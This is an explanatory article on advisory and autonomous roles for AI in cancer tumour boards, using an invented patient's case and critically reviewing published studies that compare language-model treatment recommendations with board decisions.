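# Advisory and autonomous roles for AI in tumour boards, and the clinician oversight they require

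## What does a tumour board decide, and what roles can AI have in it?

A tumour board is a regular meeting at which cancer specialists review patients' cases and recommend a plan for each. In Britain it is usually called a multidisciplinary team meeting, or MDT. Surgeons, oncologists (doctors who treat cancer with drugs or radiation), radiologists, pathologists and specialist nurses attend, and a coordinator keeps the list of cases. Cancer Research UK's *Improving the effectiveness of multidisciplinary team meetings in cancer services* dates the arrival of these teams in the UK to 1995 and describes their weekly work as discussing individual cases and recommending treatment. Because the board only recommends treatment, it begins later, once the treating clinician has talked with the patient and ordered it.

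Universities, hospitals and technology companies are now building AI systems for tumour boards. Some summarise the patient's records, some estimate risk, and some recommend a treatment. Their developers almost always describe the role as advisory, meaning that the AI supplies information or a recommendation and nothing happens to the patient until a named clinician decides. In an autonomous role, the AI's output takes effect without a clinician deciding on the individual case.

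Other branches of medicine hold similar meetings. In heart teams, cardiologists and cardiac surgeons choose between treatments such as a stent and bypass surgery, and transplant selection meetings consider who should join a waiting list. Raine et al. (2014) studied 12 teams in and around London, of which four dealt with cancer and the others with heart failure, memory disorders and mental illness. A refusal at a transplant meeting can prevent a patient from getting a transplant at all, whereas the treating clinician and the patient remain free to choose something other than what a tumour board recommends.

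### One case through the board

Mrs Hall, an invented patient, is 71. A surgeon has removed a cancer from her colon. The pathologist has found tumour cells in two nearby lymph nodes, and scans show no spread to other organs. This is stage III colon cancer, and the usual next step is a few months of chemotherapy to lower the chance that the disease returns.

Mrs Hall's surgeon refers her to the board. Clinicians typically do this by filling in a digital file and emailing it, according to pharmaphorum's *Delayed decisions*. A good referral includes the question for the board (which chemotherapy, if any, and how soon?) and the facts needed to answer it. The coordinator adds Mrs Hall to the list. Before the meeting, the radiologist reviews her scans again, the pathologist does the same with her slides, and someone prepares to present her case.

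The board members who discuss Mrs Hall's case may never have met her. About 40 different boards meet each week at Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge, according to Cancerworld, a magazine that described the hospital's prostate cancer board. That board spends the first part of its Monday afternoon on patients from regional hospitals, whose own teams dial in. For Mrs Hall, the surgeon summarises her age, operation and general health, and the radiologist and pathologist add their findings. An oncologist suggests a regimen, others object or agree, the chair states the recommendation and the coordinator records it.

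Mrs Hall does not attend the meeting. One respondent to the survey in the Royal College of Radiologists' *Evaluating cancer multidisciplinary team (MDT) meetings* (2026) complained that boards "miss one major component: the patient". Her wishes and current condition become fully clear only when her treating clinician, an oncologist, sees her in clinic. She may not want chemotherapy, or she may be frailer than the referral suggested. When boards overlook such information, their recommendations are often not carried out, because the patient finds the plan unacceptable or the clinician finds it unsuitable. Whatever the board recommends, the treating clinician orders the treatment and is responsible for it.

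An AI output presented at the meeting is therefore advice to a body that itself gives advice. Before the patient receives a drug, the board must agree to recommend it and the treating clinician must order it. These decisions serve as two checks on the AI output only if both the board and the clinician look at the underlying records. If the board relies on the summary and the clinician relies on the board, both can miss something the summary left out.

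### Why hospitals want help

Developers most often quote the time a board spends on each patient. The figure comes from Cancer Research UK's *Expert cancer meetings are under growing pressure* (11 January 2017), which announced the results of a study in which researchers observed 624 patient discussions at 24 meetings. The average discussion lasted three minutes, and more than half lasted two minutes or less. On average, only three experts contributed to each. The UK's boards had held 1.4 million patient discussions in the previous year, and the charity said the number had grown by 20 per cent a year since 2011.

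The University of Oxford (2025), announcing its own AI assistant, cited the charity's work as showing that teams "often have less than two minutes" for a patient. This slightly overstates the finding, which was closer to two minutes or less in just over half of cases. Oxford also credits the same review with finding that gaps in information lead boards to postpone 7% of cases, but that figure does not appear in the charity's announcement.

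The observations are nearly ten years old, and newer evidence comes from clinicians' reports rather than timed meetings. The Royal College of Radiologists surveyed 1,455 people who attend boards across the UK between May and July 2025. Breast cancer boards typically discussed 61 to 80 patients in two to three hours, or one and a half to three minutes per patient. Most other boards discussed 21 to 40 patients in one to two hours. Overall, 37% of respondents said that too little time to discuss patients adequately was a problem. Respondents volunteered through professional networks and may care more than most about how well boards work. Even so, their answers don't suggest that the time pressure has eased.

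Besides lack of time, respondents to the same survey complained of referral forms with too little detail (44%), repeated discussions of the same patients (44%) and pathology results that had not arrived (40%). AI could help with only some of these problems. Software that summarises long records may shorten the hour or two that clinicians typically spend preparing for each meeting, but it cannot supply biopsy findings that the laboratory has not yet reported.

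Reformers have also tried to reduce the number of cases that the full board discusses. Cancer Research UK proposed that a smaller group of experts review straightforward cases under agreed protocols, to leave the full meeting more time for difficult ones. A national pilot followed, and NHS England issued guidance along these lines in 2020 (Soukup, Lamb and colleagues, *Streamlining cancer multidisciplinary team meetings*, 2020). Uptake has been slow. Only 46% of the College's respondents had heard of the guidance, and just 13% of those reported that their boards had fully implemented it. Respondents still asked for better case selection far more often than for any other improvement.

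Their views on AI were mixed. Of 693 comments on the subject, 327 expressed openness to trying it, 281 uncertainty and 85 dislike. The most common use mentioned was help with clinical decisions (123 mentions), followed by administrative support for the meetings (113). The most common reservation, raised in 78 comments, was that the health service should get its ordinary digital equipment working first.

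In much of the world, tumour boards are scarce, and many hospitals lack the specialists to convene one. Some developers present AI as a substitute for a board in these hospitals. This differs from helping a busy board in Oxford or Cambridge because there may be no group of experts at hand to notice a mistake.

### The kinds of tool

The simplest tool is a risk model. It takes a fixed list of facts about the patient, such as age, cancer stage and tumour features, and returns a probability. For Mrs Hall, that might be the chance that her cancer returns within five years, with and without chemotherapy. The probability is an information output because it leaves the choice of treatment open.

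A guideline matcher is software that compares a patient's details with the criteria in treatment guidelines, such as those published by the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) and the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), and returns the treatment options that fit. A clinician can usually trace the result back to a particular line of the guideline. However, incomplete or incorrect details can lead to a poor match, and a patient with several illnesses may not fit any line well.

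Both of these need structured data, but hospital records are mostly prose. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text, can read clinic letters, scan reports and pathology reports and write a summary or a recommendation in ordinary language. This makes them attractive for a board's preparatory work. They can also fail in a new way, because a fluent summary can leave out an important fact without the visible gap that an empty field leaves on a form.

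The newest designs divide the work among several LLM-based programs, or agents, each with its own task and access to data. Microsoft's Healthcare Agent Orchestrator, which its developers present in *Demo* (2025), has separate agents for patient history, radiology, pathology, staging and clinical guidelines, and a coordinating program that passes work between them. This division of labour copies a tumour board's, and there is some evidence that it helps. Oncology News Australia's *Tumour board–inspired AI system improves interpretation of oncology guidelines* reports that a multi-agent guideline reader built by Jiasheng Wang and colleagues performed worse when the researchers removed particular agents. However, they tested it on interpreting guidelines, which is a narrower job than planning a patient's care, and they say it needs further validation before clinical use.

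Developers usually judge such tools by concordance, the degree to which the AI's recommendation matches the board's. High concordance doesn't prove that the AI's recommendations are correct, because the board can be wrong. The review *Artificial intelligence in multidisciplinary tumor boards enhancing decision making and clinical outcomes* (2025) reports that concordance is commonly 70% to 90%, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *LLM Agent Shows Concordance With Tumor Board Decisions in Hematologic Malignancies* (2026) gives a recent example from blood cancers.

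TrustedMDT, the assistant that Oxford announced in December 2025, shows how the pieces fit together. Andrew Soltan, an oncologist and engineer at the university, led its design. It has three agents:

- The summarisation agent reads the patient's electronic record, including radiology, pathology and biomarker tests (laboratory measurements that help to predict how a tumour will behave), and writes a short summary specific to the tumour.
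- The staging agent works out the stage of the disease under the international standards.
- The treatment planning agent drafts recommendations, which University of Oxford's *An AI Copilot for Cancer Care, from Oxford University* says rest on current NCCN and ESMO guidelines.

Each agent contains a team of sub-agents with access to particular data and tools. Soltan argues that this reduces guessing, because the system has to reason through the guidelines and check its work against the patient's history. The agents run through Microsoft's orchestrator inside Microsoft Teams, which Oxford's boards already use for video meetings. Clinicians can type in new facts during the discussion and ask for the reasons behind a recommendation. Soltan says "the human remains the final decision-maker".

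According to the University of Oxford, the pilot's first phase runs the tool on anonymous cases and compares its output with expert decisions and physicians' preferences. The second tests how well it summarises, supports discussion and drafts plans in simulated boards with clinicians from Oxford University Hospitals. Neither phase, as Oxford describes them, lets the tool influence a real patient's care, and the university says further studies are needed before it could be considered safe enough for clinical practice. Microsoft contributed to the computing costs but has no part in designing or running the study. Soltan, Patel and Sharma (2025) published the protocol that November in *The TrustedMDT multi-agent ai copilot for tumour boards*. No results from either phase appear to be public as of October 2026.

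TrustedMDT also shows why a single label for a whole product can be too coarse. Its summary is information, its treatment plan is a recommendation, and the cancer stage it gives falls between the two. The stage looks like a fact, but in many cancers it largely determines which treatments the board will consider.

### Four roles, and what happens if no clinician acts

The same LLM could write background for a tumour board to read or send an order to the pharmacy, depending on what the hospital connects it to. Classifying AI by what happens to the patient if no clinician does anything is therefore more useful than classifying it by the kind of software, and gives four roles.

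These roles can be compared with the five levels of automation that Bitterman, Aerts and Mak proposed for medicine in 2020, based on those used for self-driving cars. *When Doctors and AI Interact* lists the levels as data presentation, clinical decision-support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation.

| Role | If no clinician acts | Advisory or autonomous | Nearest level on the 2020 scale |
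|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | Nothing happens to the patient | Advisory | Data presentation |
| Recommendation needing acceptance | The recommendation waits, and treatment does not start | Advisory | Clinical decision-support |
| Recommendation that stands unless vetoed | Treatment goes ahead when the time for a veto runs out | Autonomous, if nobody reviews the case | Conditional automation |
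| Autonomous action | Treatment goes ahead | Autonomous | High or full automation |

The fit is loose because the 2020 scale measures more than the effect of silence. It also considers who watches for problems and responds to them, whether a backup decision-maker is available, and how narrow a range of patients and settings the system covers. High automation differs from full automation in breadth. A fully automated system would work in any medical setting, which the 2020 paper describes as unlikely to be safe in the near term. A risk estimate could count as either data presentation or decision-support.

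The veto role fits least well. Under conditional automation, a clinician stands by as backup, and the system can be set up to call for help. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, a legal analysis of automated decisions in healthcare, describes a similar middle category, in which the AI makes the decision but asks for human input in certain instances. A veto offers less protection because the clinician has to notice the problem unprompted.

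*When Doctors and AI Interact* raises a more general objection to such scales, which is that "autonomy" is hard to define for an algorithm that depends on the many people who helped to shape its instructions. This objection is stronger against any claim that software is autonomous in itself than against the four roles, because the roles describe an order of events in a hospital, namely whether a clinician decides before the treatment starts.

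Mrs Hall's case shows why that order matters. Suppose the AI proposes chemotherapy based on capecitabine, a tablet that the body converts into the older drug fluorouracil and a standard choice for stage III colon cancer. The kidneys clear the drug's breakdown products, and Mrs Hall's kidney function has recently declined. Ten days before the meeting, another hospital admitted her with severe dehydration from a stomach infection. Her creatinine clearance, a measure of how fast the kidneys filter the blood, fell from 75 to 24 millilitres a minute. European product information rules out capecitabine below 30. The US label dropped that prohibition in 2022 but gives no established dose for such patients. The AI's summary contains only the normal result from before her operation.

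In the information-only role, the AI gives the board the summary and perhaps an estimate of her risk of recurrence, but it does not name a drug. The error can still do harm, because members who read that her kidneys are normal may choose capecitabine themselves, and the record will show a plan that humans devised. Restricting the AI to information limits what it can initiate, but does not prevent a wrong or missing fact from influencing the discussion.

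If the AI's recommendation needs acceptance, capecitabine appears on the screen as the proposed plan. The board has to adopt it and the treating clinician has to order it, and a new blood test in clinic would reveal the mistake before Mrs Hall took the first tablet. But if everyone assumes that a colleague has dealt with the recommendation, Mrs Hall gets no chemotherapy. The same inaction would delay treatment by weeks for a patient who could safely have started.

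The hospital could change one rule in this example, so that the order goes to the pharmacy at five o'clock on Friday unless the treating clinician cancels it. The recommendation, the summary and the missing result are unchanged. If the oncologist is on leave that week, the prescription goes out. The system doesn't request a review, because it lacks the blood result that would have prompted one. The log records only that nobody objected, so it can't be used to tell whether a clinician read the case and agreed or never opened it. If nobody reviewed a patient's case, the decision was autonomous, even though the hospital might call the arrangement clinician oversight.

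In a milder version, which is easier to imagine in a crowded meeting, the AI's proposal becomes the board's recommendation unless a member objects, but the treating clinician must still order the drug. The AI's role remains advisory, because Mrs Hall gets no drug until a named person decides. Yet the oncologist in clinic may believe that the specialists chose capecitabine for her, when they simply did not object to the AI's proposal.

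With autonomous action, there is no Friday deadline for a clinician to meet, and the order goes to the pharmacy as soon as the system produces it. Mrs Hall's safety would then depend on whatever later checks the hospital had kept, such as a pharmacist asking for a recent kidney test before dispensing. TrustedMDT does not work this way, although a few diagnostic systems elsewhere in medicine already act without a clinician's decision on each patient.

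## How do AI recommendations compare with tumour board decisions?

To measure concordance, researchers usually give the AI the same written case that the board receives, withhold its answer from the board, and count how often the two recommendations match. The patient is treated according to the board's plan, so a mistake by the AI does not harm the patient.

In Hyderabad, India, researchers at the Basavatarakam Indo-American Cancer Hospital submitted 106 cases, covering 21 tumour sites, to the tumour board and OpenAI's ChatGPT in parallel. According to ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?*, the recommendations matched fully in 54.7% of cases, partly in 33% and not at all in 12.3%. The researchers also scored each case on a three-point scale and reported an average of 1.42 out of 2, or about 71% of the maximum. This percentage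 includes half marks for partial matches, so it is higher than the full-match rate and should not be read as the share of patients on whom ChatGPT and the board agreed.

In the 35 partly matching cases, assessors preferred ChatGPT's plan in 21 and the board's in 14. If they had chosen by coin toss, a split at least that uneven would still occur about three times in ten, so this is weak evidence that ChatGPT did better. Agreement was highest on whether to aim for a cure, where 84.6% of cases matched fully, and lowest on the choice of drugs and of further tests. ESMO Daily Reporter gives the model as "GPT-4 or GPT-5". OpenAI released these in March 2023 and August 2025, so the results may mix two very different models.

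Oncologists in Ankara reached a conclusion much less favourable to AI. In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence (ChatGPT-4o) in Supporting Tumor Board Decisions*, Karabuğa, Karaçin and colleagues (2025) chose 102 difficult cases, such as patients with failed earlier treatment, several illnesses or no clear guidelines. They asked ChatGPT-4o, a model from May 2024, for an open-ended plan for each case. Two oncologists scored the board's and ChatGPT's plans from 1 to 5. One gave the board the higher score in 36 cases and ChatGPT in 7; the other favoured the board in 34 and ChatGPT in 11.

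The Ankara team describes the concordance as low, but it compared the plans' scores, not the plans themselves. Two very different plans can both earn a 4, and a rater can give similar plans a 4 and a 5. Both raters gave the board and ChatGPT equal scores in more than half of the cases. The raters also knew which plan came from the AI, which may have favoured the board. The prompts were in Turkish, which may have put ChatGPT at a disadvantage. The study is fair evidence that oncologists preferred the board's plans for hard cases. It doesn't show how often ChatGPT recommended the same treatment, so it doesn't really contradict the Hyderabad result.

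Other work does suggest that agreement falls as cases get harder. Karabuğa and colleagues cite a study of 610 patients by Erdat and colleagues, in which GPT-4 agreed closely with a board overall but notably less in rare and complex cases. They also cite Ammo and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-4o on only five patient scenarios and rated it moderately effective for sarcomas, which are rare cancers of bone and soft tissue.

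### Agreement beyond chance

When most patients get the same treatment, the percentage of cases in which an AI agrees with the board can make the AI look better than it is. If a board recommends surgery for 90 of 100 patients, a program that recommends surgery for 90 patients chosen at random would still agree with the board on about 82 of the 100.

Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa, written κ:

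κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of cases in which the AI and the board would match if each kept its overall mix of recommendations but assigned them to cases at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The random surgery program scores 0 despite its 82% agreement. Researchers conventionally call values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but these thresholds don't mark any change in patient safety.

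In *Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards*, Dogan, Bartin and colleagues (2025) compared ChatGPT-4o with a board in Van, Turkey, on 100 patients, about two-thirds of whom had cancers of the digestive system. They report a concordance rate of 76.4% and a κ of 0.764. They seem to have confused the two measures, because the figures can be equal only if chance agreement is zero or agreement is perfect, and neither was true here.

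Their table of decisions makes it possible to check. The board recommended neoadjuvant treatment (drugs or radiation before surgery) for 45 patients, and ChatGPT did so for 37. By chance, both would choose it in 0.45 × 0.37, or 16.7%, of cases. The same sum for immediate surgery, which the board chose 36 times and ChatGPT 39 times, gives 14.0%. The rarer recommendations add 1.5%, so chance agreement comes to 32.2%. The recommendations actually matched in 84 cases. Therefore:

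κ = (0.84 − 0.322) / (1 − 0.322) = 0.518 / 0.678 = 0.764

The reported κ is correct, and the "76.4%" is evidently κ written as a percentage. The true concordance was 84%, so the researchers understated their result, and their discussion of the "remaining 23.6%" should concern 16 patients. Later papers have repeated the 76.4% as a concordance rate.

Neither number measures how serious the disagreements were. In half of the 16 mismatches, the board wanted treatment before surgery and ChatGPT recommended operating straight away. One of these patients had pancreatic cancer that had grown into blood vessels, and the board considered it inoperable. In another case, the board chose surgery for a tumour causing an obstruction, whereas ChatGPT recommended treatment before surgery. Each of these cases counts as one mismatch, as does a disagreement over whether to remove a large polyp or watch it.

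*Discrepancies Between MDT Recommendations and AI-Generated Decisions in Gynecologic Oncology* (Pergialiotis, Thomakos and colleagues, 2026), a larger concordance study, shows how far κ and percentage agreement can diverge. It compared ChatGPT's recommendations with those of a board in Athens for 599 women with cancer of the cervix, womb, ovary or vulva. The two agreed on targeted therapy (drugs aimed at particular features of a tumour) in 93.2% of cases, the highest rate for any decision, but κ for targeted and hormonal therapy was the lowest, at 0.56. Few of the women were candidates for these drugs, so ChatGPT and the board could agree in most cases by not recommending any. For chemotherapy, agreement was slightly lower at 91.8%, but κ was higher at 0.73.

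The Athens team counted only major differences, such as surgery in place of chemoradiation, and ignored differences in the drug regimen or the number of cycles. A plan to give Mrs Hall capecitabine would therefore match a plan to give her a drug that her kidneys could tolerate, because both are chemotherapy. High agreement on whether to give chemotherapy is reassuring about broad strategy, but it doesn't show that an AI can be trusted to prescribe.

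Agreement on stage was lower, at 77.1%. Even this figure appears to overstate agreement, because 243 of the women had relapsed and the researchers say they compared stages only for newly diagnosed disease. Among the 361 women listed in their tables as having early or advanced disease, ChatGPT and the board disagreed on the stage in 129, or 36%. Disagreement reached 47% in early cancer of the womb, where recent staging rules take account of molecular tests. Since many boards choose treatment largely by stage, an AI that passes its own staging to a later step, as TrustedMDT's agents do, could carry a staging error into its treatment plan.

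Pergialiotis and colleagues also found that the odds of a major disagreement about treatment were 2.8 times as high for women whose cancer had returned, after adjusting for tumour type, stage and general fitness. A board has to consider how earlier surgery and radiation have affected the patient, and a written summary may contain little about this.

It is unclear which version of ChatGPT this study used. The researchers say they used "ChatGPT-5.0" in March 2025, five months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so either the date or the name must be wrong.

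### Newer models do not always agree more

In *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors*, Palzer, Genchev and colleagues (2026) used two of the most recent models in this literature, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (released in March 2026) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 (released in February 2026). They gave both models the registration forms of 100 patients whose cases a board in Aachen, Germany, had discussed in 2022 and 2023. Half the patients had bile duct cancer and half had hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver.

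| Model and cancer | Matching recommendations | κ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, bile duct | 80% | 0.688 |
| GPT-5.4, hepatocellular | 66% | 0.604 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, bile duct | 56% | 0.425 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, hepatocellular | 38% | 0.314 |

GPT-5.4's agreement with the tumour board was 14 points lower for hepatocellular carcinoma than for the other cancer, but κ, which corrects for chance agreement, fell only from 0.688 to 0.604. Hepatocellular carcinoma has more possible treatments, including transplantation, ablation and several drugs, so the model and the board are less likely to choose the same one by chance. The gap between the models is harder to discount because both read the same forms.

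Much of the disagreement with the board came from requests for more tests. Claude recommended further diagnostics for 22 of the 50 patients with bile duct cancer, compared with 5 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for the board. Recommending a scan before treatment counts as a mismatch, just as recommending the wrong operation does. The consequences differ, because an unnecessary scan wastes time and money while an unnecessary operation can't be undone. A hospital choosing between these models would need to know which kind of mismatch each one tends to produce.

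The results probably don't show the best that either model can do. The researchers switched off the features that let the models reason at length and tested each case only once. They also entered all the cases in the same chat, so details from earlier patients could have influenced later answers. Both models were less than five months old when the paper appeared, yet Claude agreed with its board less often than ChatGPT-4o had agreed with the board in Van. The cancers, boards and categories differed, so it is unwise to rank models by comparing percentages across studies.

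### Why a board's decision is not a ground truth

Suppose Mrs Hall's board and an AI had both received the summary with her old, normal kidney result, and both had recommended capecitabine. A concordance study would have recorded agreement, even though she could not safely take the drug. If the AI had asked for a new kidney test instead, the study would have recorded a disagreement.

A tumour board's agreement with an AI system can change because the board revises its own decisions. Dogan and colleagues describe a study in which Somashekhar and colleagues ran IBM's Watson for Oncology, a commercial treatment adviser, in 2016 on breast cancer cases that a board had decided between 2014 and 2016. Watson's recommendations matched 73% of the original decisions. When the board reviewed the disputed cases again without seeing Watson's recommendations, agreement rose to 93%, although the patients'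 details and the recommendations had not changed. Some of the original disagreement had arisen because treatments had changed since the board first met.

The increase to 93% needs some caution because the board reconsidered only the cases in which it had disagreed with Watson, so agreement could rise but not fall. The board might also have changed its mind about some of the matching cases if it had reviewed them. Results from other Watson studies are harder to use when taken from secondary sources. For one study of 405 patients, Dogan and colleagues report a concordance of 92.4% in their text but 72% in their table.

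The Aachen team had the same timing problem, with a longer gap. It told the models to use only the clinical information available at the original meeting, but the training data of a model released in 2026 may include trial results that were not yet published in 2022. Palzer and colleagues state that agreement with the board does not show that a recommendation is correct, and they followed up some of the disagreements. In four bile duct cases, GPT-5.4's recommendations leaned less towards surgery than the board's, and all four patients had surgery. Two of them had the whole tumour removed without serious complications and were alive at the time of writing. This gives some support to the board's judgement in those two cases, though nobody can know how the patients would have fared on the AI's plan.

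Outside experts can judge the recommendations of both the AI and the board. Viculin, Vrdoljak and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making*, using 100 consecutive lung cancer cases from Split, Croatia. They gave the board's paperwork, without its conclusion, to GPT-5-Thinking (August 2025) and a reasoning model from DeepSeek, whose R1 line began in January 2025. Two lung oncologists from other hospitals then graded the answers from 1 to 5, with no labels showing their source.

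GPT-5's recommendations averaged 4.90 in the first 50 cases, compared with 4.14 for the board's. In the other 50, which the board discussed knowing that researchers would compare its recommendations with AI's, the averages were 4.79 and 4.34. Taken at face value, this is the strongest result for AI in any of these studies, because specialists who had no part in the board's decisions rated the AI's recommendations higher.

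However, GPT-5 and the board were graded differently. GPT-5's score is the average of separate grades for its advice on imaging, pathology and treatment, whereas the board received a single overall grade. GPT-5 did best on imaging and pathology. In the later 50 cases, its grade for treatment alone was 4.46, barely above the board's 4.34. The researchers also point out that a model can produce a "full checklist" of suggestions, which graders may reward. A busy board has less reason to write down every test it considered and rejected. Graders may also have recognised GPT-5's answers by their length and orderliness, even without labels.

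A more worrying problem with the method is that the two graders often disagreed about how good the board's decisions were. Before conferring, they gave the same grade in only 30.7% of cases (κ = 0.17), though many of their grades were only a point apart and they settled the differences by discussion. If two experienced specialists disagree this much, the gap between GPT-5 and the board depends heavily on who does the grading.

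A model with a high average score can also give dangerous answers. The Croatian team re-examined every case in which a model scored 2 or less for treatment or overall usefulness. GPT-5 had 3 such cases out of 100 and DeepSeek had 16. In one, a model recommended nivolumab, a drug that activates the immune system, for a patient with an aortic aneurysm and a clot in a large blood vessel, without discussing the risk. In several others, the models proposed aggressive treatment when they should first have asked for tests to confirm the stage. Viculin and colleagues did not show the board the models' advice, so they could not find out whether the board would have caught these mistakes or adopted GPT-5's better suggestions.

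### Showing the AI's plan to the board

A hospital that buys an advisory tool will still have its board, so it needs to know whether the board decides better with the AI than without it. Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, tested this on a very small scale with real patients in Mainz, Germany.

Researchers gave a tumour board's registration forms for 17 patients with head and neck cancer to two small models, Google's gemma-3-12b (March 2025) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (August 2025). Both ran on an ordinary laptop, so no records left the hospital. The board discussed each patient as usual and reached a decision before seeing the two AI recommendations. The ethics committee had required this order, and it allowed the board to change its plan only if a recommendation revealed something the board had overlooked or misjudged.

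In one of the 17 cases, the board added a follow-up examination after Gemma's output mentioned an incidental CT finding, which was unrelated to the question before the board and which nobody had yet followed up. One case is 6% of the total, but with so few patients the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 29%. The study also did not compare Gemma with a human second reader, and a junior doctor with 15 minutes and the same form might have noticed the finding too.

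The models' treatment advice was much less useful. Gemma put the board's preferred treatment first in 6 of the 17 cases and gpt-oss did so in 7. For another 7 patients, gpt-oss gave no clear treatment recommendation and suggested more examinations, often a PET-CT scan. Board members flagged potentially hazardous information in 27% of their ratings for gemma and 17% for gpt-oss. Several members rated each answer, so these are not percentages of patients. In some cases the models mistook a biopsy under anaesthetic for an operation to remove the tumour. In others they ignored the patient's earlier radiotherapy, even though the form mentioned it.

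These were weak models by the standards of 2026, and neither had access to the guidelines that the prompt told it to follow. Larger models given the guidelines would probably make fewer such errors. The one useful contribution was to flag an unresolved item in the paperwork, which the board could verify by looking at the scan report. Members could not check a full treatment plan so quickly. Gemma's answers had a median length of 256 words, compared with 20 for the board's recommendations.

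In this study, the board made its decision before seeing the AI's output, which protected patients from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. This order may also have limited the AI's benefit, because people are often reluctant to reopen a decision they have just made. A hospital that shows the AI's plan at the start of the discussion might benefit more from it but would lose this protection. Experiments that give boards deliberately wrong advice could measure the effect of losing it.

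### The Ukrainian comparison

In *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline−based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board*, Ivashchuk and Hovornyan (2026) divided 728 patients at four regional cancer hospitals in Ukraine into four groups and followed them for six months after the decision. A board alone planned treatment for 226 patients, an AI alone for 206, a board with AI for 147, and a single doctor with AI for 149.

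Their system used LLMs to turn the NCCN guidelines, the patient's data and the doctor's question into a structured form. An LLM then drafted a recommendation, and the same model, in a second request, scored the draft from 0 to 100 for consistency with the guidelines and the patient's details. The system withheld any draft that scored below 80 or raised a critical safety problem. This filter is sensible, but a model that misinterprets a guideline when drafting a plan may repeat the error when checking it. In the group with both a board and the AI, the two worked separately, and the board met again if their recommendations differed.

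The researchers then found that, within six months, the diagnosis or treatment plan had changed for 28.08% of patients with the board alone, 24.3% with the AI alone and 14.73% with the board and AI together. They concluded that the combination worked best and that AI can't replace a board.

| Group | Patients at start | Followed to six months | Diagnosis changed | Plan changed | Stated combined figure | Preparation plus decision, minutes | Stated total, minutes |
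|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board alone | 226 | 203 | 37 | 51 | 57 | 21.3 + 15.6 = 36.9 | 36.9 |
| AI alone | 206 | 197 | 39 | 45 | 48 | 19.7 + 2.1 = 21.8 | 22.4 |
| Board with AI | 147 | 129 | 16 | 20 | 19 | 26.9 + 4.9 = 31.8 | 29.2 |

The difference between 28.08% and 14.73% is too large to attribute to chance alone, but it has several other possible explanations, and some of the numbers can't be right. If the results held up, they would be a strong argument for adding AI to boards.

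Ivashchuk and Hovornyan do not explain how they allocated patients to the groups. If doctors chose who went into each group, they may have sent the simpler cases to the group with AI. Patients in different groups may also have come from different hospitals or years. A significance test can't correct for such differences, because it assumes that the groups were alike to begin with.

The patients were also unusual. The study included only people aged 20 to 60 with newly diagnosed cancer, and excluded anyone who had another moderate or severe illness or doubts about the use of AI. Their average age was 37.6, which is surprisingly young for a group in which lung cancer was the most common diagnosis and 64 patients had prostate cancer. The patients in Van averaged 58, and those with hepatocellular carcinoma in Aachen 68. Mrs Hall, at 71, would have been too old to take part. Other researchers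 found that AI and boards tend to disagree on cases like hers, in which age or another illness complicates the standard treatment.

Some patients also left the study before six months, including 18 of the 147 in the group with a board and AI. One of several reasons the researchers give is that patients came to meet the exclusion criteria, which included relapse. If the researchers removed patients because their cancer had returned, they removed people whose plans were especially likely to change. The study counts only 19 patients as having a change, so results from the 18 missing patients could have altered the comparison considerably.

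The figure of 19 can't be right, because 16 patients in the same group had a change of diagnosis and 20 had a change of plan. The combined figure must be at least 20 if it counts patients with either change, and at most 16 if it counts only those with both. It is safer to compare changes of plan alone, which affected 25.1% of patients after a board and 15.5% after a board with AI. The board with AI still did better, but by less than the paper's main result suggests.

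Ivashchuk and Hovornyan also do not state whether a clinician reviewed each plan in the AI-only group before treatment began, although they describe the LLM as giving the decision. If nobody did, the AI had an autonomous role, and the similar rates of change for AI alone and the board alone would be remarkable. If doctors reviewed and corrected the plans, the result reflects doctors using AI. This uncertainty makes the study unsuitable as evidence for letting AI act alone.

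It is also unclear which AI the researchers tested. They name GPT-5.1 as the model that wrote and checked the recommendations, but they collected the boards' reports from January 2023 to October 2025, and OpenAI did not release even GPT-5 until August 2025. For most of that period, they must have used another model or run the AI retrospectively, when its advice could no longer influence a patient's treatment.

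Even with perfect records, a changed plan would be an ambiguous measure of quality. Ivashchuk and Hovornyan did not analyse why plans changed. Some changes correct a mistake, but others follow from a new scan, a side effect, a drug shortage or the patient's own wishes. If Mrs Hall's oncologist saw her new kidney result and replaced capecitabine, the change would count against the board in this study, whereas the plan would count as stable if nobody repeated the test and she took the tablets. A low rate of change could therefore mean that the original plans were good or that nobody reviewed them.

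The board with AI also had the advantage of discussing a case a second time whenever it disagreed with the AI, a trigger that the board working alone lacked. This advantage did not depend on the quality of the AI's advice. Picking out doubtful cases for another look may be a real benefit of the software, but a second human reader could do the same. To separate the effect of the advice from that of the second discussion, researchers would have to give boards without AI a similar number of second discussions.

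The time savings are less certain than they appear because some of the reported times don't add up. Preparation time and decision time should sum to the total, and for the board alone they do. In the AI-only group they sum to 21.8 minutes, but the stated total is 22.4. For the board with AI they sum to 31.8 minutes, but the stated total is 29.2. Rounding would explain a difference of only about a tenth of a minute, so the researchers may have averaged the figures over different sets of patients or made a mistake. The claimed 21% saving for the board with AI falls to about 14% if the total is calculated from its parts.

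The Ukrainian boards spent nearly 16 minutes deciding on each patient without AI and about 5 minutes with it. Preparation took over five minutes longer with the AI, because someone had to load and interpret the patient's data. A British board would be unlikely to save as much time, because observers of British boards timed the average discussion at only three minutes.

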